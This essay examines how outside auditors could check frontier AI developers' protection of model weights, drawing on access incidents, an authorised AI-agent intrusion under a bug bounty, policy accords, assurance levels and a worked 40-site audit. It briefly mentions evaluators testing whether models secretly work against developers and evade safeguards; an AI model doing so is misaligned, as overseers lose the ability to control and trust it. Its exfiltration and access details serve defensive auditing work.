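In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. A small group of outsiders gained access the same day. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, reports that they belonged to a private online chat group and used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users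 access to Claude Mythos*, they guessed the model's online address from Anthropic's naming habits, which they had learned from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give AI developers feedback. They reportedly built simple websites with the model and avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic would not notice them.

According to Anthropic's account in the August report, as summarised by rud.is, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets its holder send requests to a model. The key gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and to other models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and said the group had reached no weights or customer data.

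An API key lets its holder query a model while the weights stay on the server, so the case is not an example of weight theft. It isn't evidence that the weights were safe either, because there is no sign that the group tried to reach them. API access does offer a slower way to copy some of a model's abilities, which is to train another model on its answers. Anthropic counts this as a successful attack only if somebody collects roughly 10,000 or more exchanges and the new model gets measurably better at risky tasks. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that this group did so.

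The case is more informative about contractors and alarms. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations, but a contractor's platform offered a way around the restriction. The 90-minute response was fast, but it came after two weeks of access, so an auditor who saw only the response time would judge the security too favourably. A thief copying weights unnoticed at one megabyte a second for two weeks would have taken about 60 per cent of the two-terabyte file.

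Anthropic also disclosed a longer failure at contractors. From May 2025 to April 2026, outside workers who give feedback on its models' answers used the models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the failure, which involved about 50,000 people. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The filters had nothing to do with weights, but an auditor who looked only at the log of flagged conversations would have found it empty for those 11 months.

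### How evidence expires

Evidence that a site is secure can become outdated even if nothing at the site changes, because attackers get better tools. In October 2026 the start-up Cathedral tried to break into Anthropic's systems under Anthropic's bug bounty programme. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days and failed, and its AI agents then got in within 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software. The agents reached some sales, personnel and IT systems but not source code or weights. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. The agents may have benefited from the humans' earlier work, but an auditor who stopped after the human attempt would have recorded a pass.

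*Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a UK government assessment that AI performance on benchmark tasks was doubling at least every four months. At that rate, the AI tools used in a security test a year ago were an eighth as capable as today's, and those used three years ago were about 1/500 as capable. Nobody knows how closely success in real break-ins follows benchmark performance. Still, on these figures, a three-year certificate seems to be poor evidence of security against an attacker who uses current tools. The growth in AI capability also affects RAND's scale, since a criminal group with a strong AI model may now be able to carry out attacks that RAND's experts in 2024 thought only states could.

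The clearest example so far came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that, while testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", pose no immediate threat to the public, and don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which cover methods that NIST selected for their expected resistance to quantum computers. Both companies moved up their switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems switching earlier.

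Suppose an auditor had confirmed in 2025 that a developer encrypted its weights whenever it moved them between sites. Even if both did their work properly, the conclusion that a thief could not read the traffic also depended on nobody being able to break the encryption, which no inspection of the sites could confirm. The companies have not named the affected methods, so an outsider can't tell whether any developer's transfers relied on them. If they did, a thief who recorded the traffic in 2025 could decrypt it later. By then, newer models may have made the stolen one less valuable, but a model that was dangerous in 2025 would still be dangerous.

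Newer methods still need retesting. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. No working systems were at risk, but until then an auditor could reasonably have accepted HAWK as strong.

An auditor can tell when evidence needs updating by recording, for each piece, the date, the attacker's tools, the assumptions about encryption and the events that would make it out of date. A new cloud provider should lead to fresh tests at the new sites, a broken cipher to a search for every link that used it, and a more capable hacking model to a new attack by skilled testers who have that model. AI developers are unusually well placed to run this last test because they have their strongest models months before most attackers have anything comparable.

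## How could an outside auditor check weight security without seeing everything?

A developer can run these tests on itself, but its customers and government must then take its word for the results. In autumn 2026 the largest American developers agreed to let outsiders check their safeguards. The agreement covers how their models behave but not who could steal them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control. First, each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and keeps them from breaking into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any faults.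 Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, though Trump called it morally binding. The White House announced deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December the companies are to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for the controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

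The accord doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor. The National Law Review notes that it also sets no testing methods or reporting requirements, doesn't require companies to publish the results, and puts no government agency in charge of oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. The argument holds, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who can audit.

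None of the four layers explicitly covers theft of weights. The auditor's job is to check the controls in the first layer, which is about what models can do and whether they misbehave. A developer could therefore get a good audit report without ever letting anyone test whether a thief could copy the model. The minimum standards due in January could close this gap if the companies choose to include security.

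### Three bills in Congress

Congress could make outside checks compulsory. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups urged the Senate to do so, arguing that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow. By early December there were three serious bills, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

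The three bills differ in who would check developers. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. As introduced in July, it would let a Commerce official license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) adds that companies training the most capable models would have to submit to review by such organisations.

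Licensing auditors would fill one of the accord's gaps, because someone other than the developer would decide who is fit to audit. But licensing alone would not add weight security to the audit. An evaluation measures what a model can do, so a regulator could approve a release without anyone having tested security by trying to copy the weights.

### Who is auditing so far

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first outside evaluator in September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work from inside Anthropic. The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic also began talks with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and would fund its own work.

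None of the four evaluators OpenAI named in November is assigned to test whether an outsider could steal its model weights. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. METR will examine the behaviour and monitoring of models in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train.

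No developer appears to have published an outside audit of how it protects its weights. The security ratings that the Financial Times reported in December came from unnamed people, not from a published report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that some leading developers hire conventional security auditors, for example for SOC 2 reports, but that outside scrutiny of weight protections is far less developed.

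### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose the AI Assurance Levels, a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. The scale is separate from RAND's security levels, which grade the defences, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a developer's security is poor.

| Level | Access and evidence | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks of querying a model, plus some internal documents and written statements from staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the paperwork | Differences between the documents and daily practice, and anything the company hides |
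| 2, moderate | Months of work with samples of logs, incident records and interviews, repeating some of the company's own tests | Careless practice and basic failures of security controls | Problems in places the auditors did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years of continuous monitoring, with full access to every model and the right to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, and tampered hardware |
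| 4, very high | Permanent checks by several independent teams, with tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and physical tests of hardware | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 it described level 1 as achievable immediately and level 2 by about the middle of the year. Levels 3 and 4 might be ready in 2027 if heavy investment began soon. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that would do the auditing, including METR and Apollo Research. They stand to benefit from demand for audits, but they also have the most experience of what developers let evaluators see.

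A level 1 audit gives almost no evidence about weight security. Its auditors query the model through the same kind of interface that customers use, and a company can protect that interface well while leaving its weight storage exposed. Level 2 is the lowest level at which auditors would expect to catch a basic failure of a security control. But level 2 auditors assume that the places they sample are typical of the rest. That assumption is weak for a developer with copies of the weights at many sites, because a thief would look for a site that is less protected than the rest. They also assume that the company isn't trying to deceive them.

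An auditor hired on the accord's deadline of 31 December would have a month before the board committee is due to meet. That is enough time for a short level 1 audit, but a level 2 audit takes months. The committee's first review will therefore probably rely on the company's own account, except where evaluators started earlier.

High assurance is hard because auditors must know that nothing is missing from what they see. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, which takes little effort and leaves little trace. They propose technical records that would be hard to fake, and rewards for employees who report a theft or a hidden computer.

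### What the company's own auditors can see

The accord's internal team could do much of the work that an outsider can't. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports directly to the board, not to the managers it reviews. Banks and listed companies have had such teams for decades.

The paper divides the work into audits of models, the systems around them and the company's decision-making. Weight protection falls under system audits, along with access controls, logs and monitoring. Model audits offer no protection against theft, since a model that refuses every dangerous request is as easy to copy as one that doesn't. System audits are also cheaper and their results stay valid longer, because logging and access rules change more slowly than models do and ordinary security auditors already know how to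 check them.

A company can staff the audit team itself, hire a firm to do the whole audit, or appoint its own chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues find that the mixed arrangement makes it easier to give people different levels of access. For example, the chief auditor could read the raw access logs while the specialists saw only the parts they needed.

Brundage and colleagues think internal auditors are not independent enough to give credible assurance on their own. An outside auditor can still use their work by repeating some of it. If the internal auditors have checked the access lists at every site, the outside auditor can recheck a random sample to see whether they did the checks they reported.

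### The auditor as a way in

Every person who can inspect a system is another person a thief can bribe, trick or hack. OpenAI has promised its evaluators access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and model checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model. A spy who couldn't get a job at OpenAI might find it easier to get into a small non-profit that evaluates its models.

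The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, studied this problem with 39 experts and Google's support. Its paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), lists seven risks of giving evaluators access to a model. Somebody could steal the model, reconstruct its abilities from its answers, tamper with it or learn to get round its safeguards. Evaluators could also expose information by accident, have their login details stolen or keep their access after the job ends. The paper rates the severity of each risk for six kinds of access, from sending queries to using the company's computers. These ratings are indicative and based on workshop participants' judgement rather than counts of incidents.

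The safeguards come from ordinary security practice. Evaluators get only the access the task requires, and only for as long as it requires, and the developer plans as though the evaluators were already compromised. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives concrete examples: temporary accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file an evaluator opens, escorts, reading rooms on the company's premises, and interfaces that let evaluators analyse a model's inner workings without receiving its weights.

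Limiting how long auditors' accounts stay open can, on its own, greatly reduce the chance that one is stolen. Suppose ten auditors each have an account at all 40 of a developer's sites, and each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being stolen. If the accounts stay open all year and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 33 per cent. If each account is open for a single week, the chance falls below 1 per cent.

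It is better to divide the work among auditors by subject, so that one sees the register of copies, another sees the access lists, and neither can reach the weights. Dividing it by site helps much less, because an auditor's account that can copy the weights is as dangerous at one site as at all 40.

An auditor of weight security rarely needs the weights. Evaluating what a model can do requires using it and may require looking inside it, but to find out whether a thief could take it, an auditor needs the settings, the logs, access to the building and some dummy files. The most sensitive thing this auditor holds is the list of weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues note that even general information about a company's security arrangements carries risk, so the list should probably stay on a machine in the developer's building.

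Some newer tools would let auditors check information without seeing all of it. A developer could compute a digital fingerprint of each day's access log, a short code that changes if anyone later alters an entry, and send only the fingerprint to the auditor. Months later, the auditor could ask to see a few days of the log and confirm that nobody had rewritten them. The fingerprint would not reveal an event that the log never recorded. Brundage and colleagues also describe one-way network devices, which let a monitoring system send out a small agreed signal but let nobody send commands back in. They describe a trial, involving Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, of hardware that keeps the model secret from the evaluator and the test questions secret from the developer. The hardware has worked only on small models that were not in commercial use.

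### An audit of 40 sites

This example audit involves a hypothetical developer that keeps a two-terabyte model at 40 sites, ten that it runs itself and 30 run by cloud providers. The developer claims that a criminal gang of up to six people could not copy the model from any site, even with tools anyone can buy and the help of one bribed employee who has no access to the weights.

The auditors first compare the developer's register of copies with their own scan of its storage. The scan finds every copy on the register and no others, so they accept that there are 40 sites.

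Next the auditors plan their visits, because only a person on site can check whether the lock on the server room works. If two of the 40 locks are broken, the auditors have to visit 31 randomly chosen sites for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one is broken, they have to visit 38.

The gang needs only one broken lock, so the auditors would have to sample 38 of the 40 sites, and they would still have a 5 per cent chance of never visiting the faulty one. Skipping two visits at $25,000 each would save only $50,000 from a bill of $1 million, so the auditors visit all 40. Even then, an inspector who notices a broken lock nine times in ten has a 10 per cent chance of missing the only one. A second inspector would cut that to 1 per cent if the two make their mistakes independently.

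The developer could save much more by holding the weights at fewer sites. If it needed only 12, auditors could inspect every one for less than a third of the price. The yearly chance of losing the model would also fall from 18 to 6 per cent, assuming an independent 0.5 per cent risk at each site. But each site would have to serve more users, so an outage would affect more of them.

The auditors then test the limit on outgoing data at every site by computer. Each night for 30 nights, a program at each site tries to send out a dummy file. In all 1,200 attempts, the limit holds the transfer to one megabyte a second and staff respond to the alarm within four hours. Even a thief who took a different part of the file from each of the 40 sites would need about 14 hours, so staff would have time to act. Repeating the test at one site adds little, but testing every site lets the auditors state what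 happened at each one during those 30 nights.

In the past year's access logs, sites 7, 19 and 33 have no records for the same 90 days. That is nearly four times as long as a thief at one site would need to copy the model at the limited speed, and the auditors can't be sure that the limit was working then. A summary could easily describe the logs as 98 per cent complete, because the gaps cover only 270 of the year's 14,600 site-days, or 1.8 per cent.

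The auditors look for another record of the same period and find the cloud provider's bills, which show how much data left each site. Sites 7 and 19 each sent out 300 gigabytes in the 90 days, too little to include a two-terabyte file. Site 33 sent out 60 terabytes, enough for 30 copies. Most of it was probably ordinary traffic, but they have no way to tell.

Finally, they stage the attack at the developer's own ten sites. Testers play the gang without warning the staff on duty, and they fail at nine sites. At Site 4, a tester enters the server room with a cleaner's borrowed badge and walks out with a dummy disk, even though the lock works perfectly. The developer then gives each cleaner a badge that works only with a fingerprint, and the same trick fails in a second test. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent,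 so the nine failures are only weak evidence that the sites are secure.

The cloud providers refuse live tests because other customers share their buildings. The auditors hold a tabletop exercise instead, in which testers describe each step of an attack and the providers' security managers explain how they would respond. The exercise reveals that nobody had decided who could cut a suspicious connection at a weekend, and the providers correct this. It can't show whether the guards would do what their managers described. Brundage and colleagues think an auditor should count an unjustified refusal against the company. These providers have a good reason, so the auditors record that no live test took place and draw no conclusion from the refusal.

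They can't endorse the developer's claim, since a tester got a disk out of Site 4. They could sign this:

> We examined how the developer protected one model's weights at 40 sites over the past year. We considered a criminal gang of up to six people with commercially available tools and one bribed employee who had no access to the weights. We did not consider government hackers or employees with approved access. We give moderate assurance, the second of four levels. The developer wrongly claimed that this gang could not copy the weights from any site. Our tester removed a dummy disk from Site 4 using a borrowed badge. The developer has since changed its badges, and the same method failed when we retried it. We visited all 40 sites and found working locks at each. The limits on outgoing data held at every site on the 30 nights we tested them. We cannot determine whether anyone copied the weights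 from Site 33 during the 90 days for which it has no access logs. Sites 7 and 19 have the same gap, but too little data left them to include the whole model. Figures for outgoing data would not reveal a disk that somebody carried out. We give no opinion on how guards at the 30 cloud sites would respond to an intruder, because the providers did not allow us to test them. This opinion expires in six months, or sooner if the developer adds a site or changes a provider, or if a new method of attack defeats any control we relied on.

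This is less than the developer wanted, but a customer can act on it. The customer could ask for live tests at the cloud sites, or ask the developer to move the weights out of Site 33 until its logging works. The public version should leave out the site numbers and the method used at Site 4.

### Objections

Cost is the most obvious obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 would cost $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 would each cost several million dollars a year. A leading developer can afford any of these, but a small one may not be able to, and Desai warns that an expensive process would leave gaps in the market. Small developers that can run their models from a few sites have a cheap way to reduce the cost, because much of the cost of checking weight security depends on the number of sites.

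Secrecy is a harder problem, because a good audit report shows an attacker where to start. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board, and in some cases to regulators, and giving the public a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. As a precedent, METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's published report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. An auditor could do the same for the caveats that Anthropic redacted in its August account of its weight security.

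Secrecy also affects what employees tell auditors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for, according to the company, breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs will be less candid in the interviews through which an auditor would learn about a borrowed badge. Developers could remove much of the doubt by stating in writing what staff may tell an auditor.

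Critics can also say that auditing is premature because auditors have no agreed standard to apply. Anthropic itself acknowledges that the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are not settled, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This is a good objection to ranking developers by their audits, because two auditors may have asked different questions, but a weaker objection to auditing at all. The auditors of the 40 sites needed a claim that named an attacker, and they could test it without an industry standard. Fixing a standard too early could even do harm if companies prepared for the checklist and attackers changed their methods.

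The objection about money is the best supported. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Tom's Guide notes that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. The day Anthropic announced the arrangement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict with the energy company Enron. Enron paid it about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing before Enron's accounts turned out to be fraudulent.

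Anthropic agrees that funding for outside audits should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR takes no money from AI companies, though critics question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators and an industry levy as possible sources without choosing between them. The pollution trial in Gujarat suggests that changing who pays should be combined with random assignment of auditors and repeat checks.

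Repeat checks would cost little. If the first auditor had passed 20 of the 40 sites without properly inspecting them, a second firm that re-inspected four sites at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of visiting at least one of those 20. If the first auditor had wrongly passed only one site, the chance of visiting it would be just 10 per cent. Four repeat visits are therefore a good test of the auditor's honesty, but a poor way to find a single site that a thief could use.
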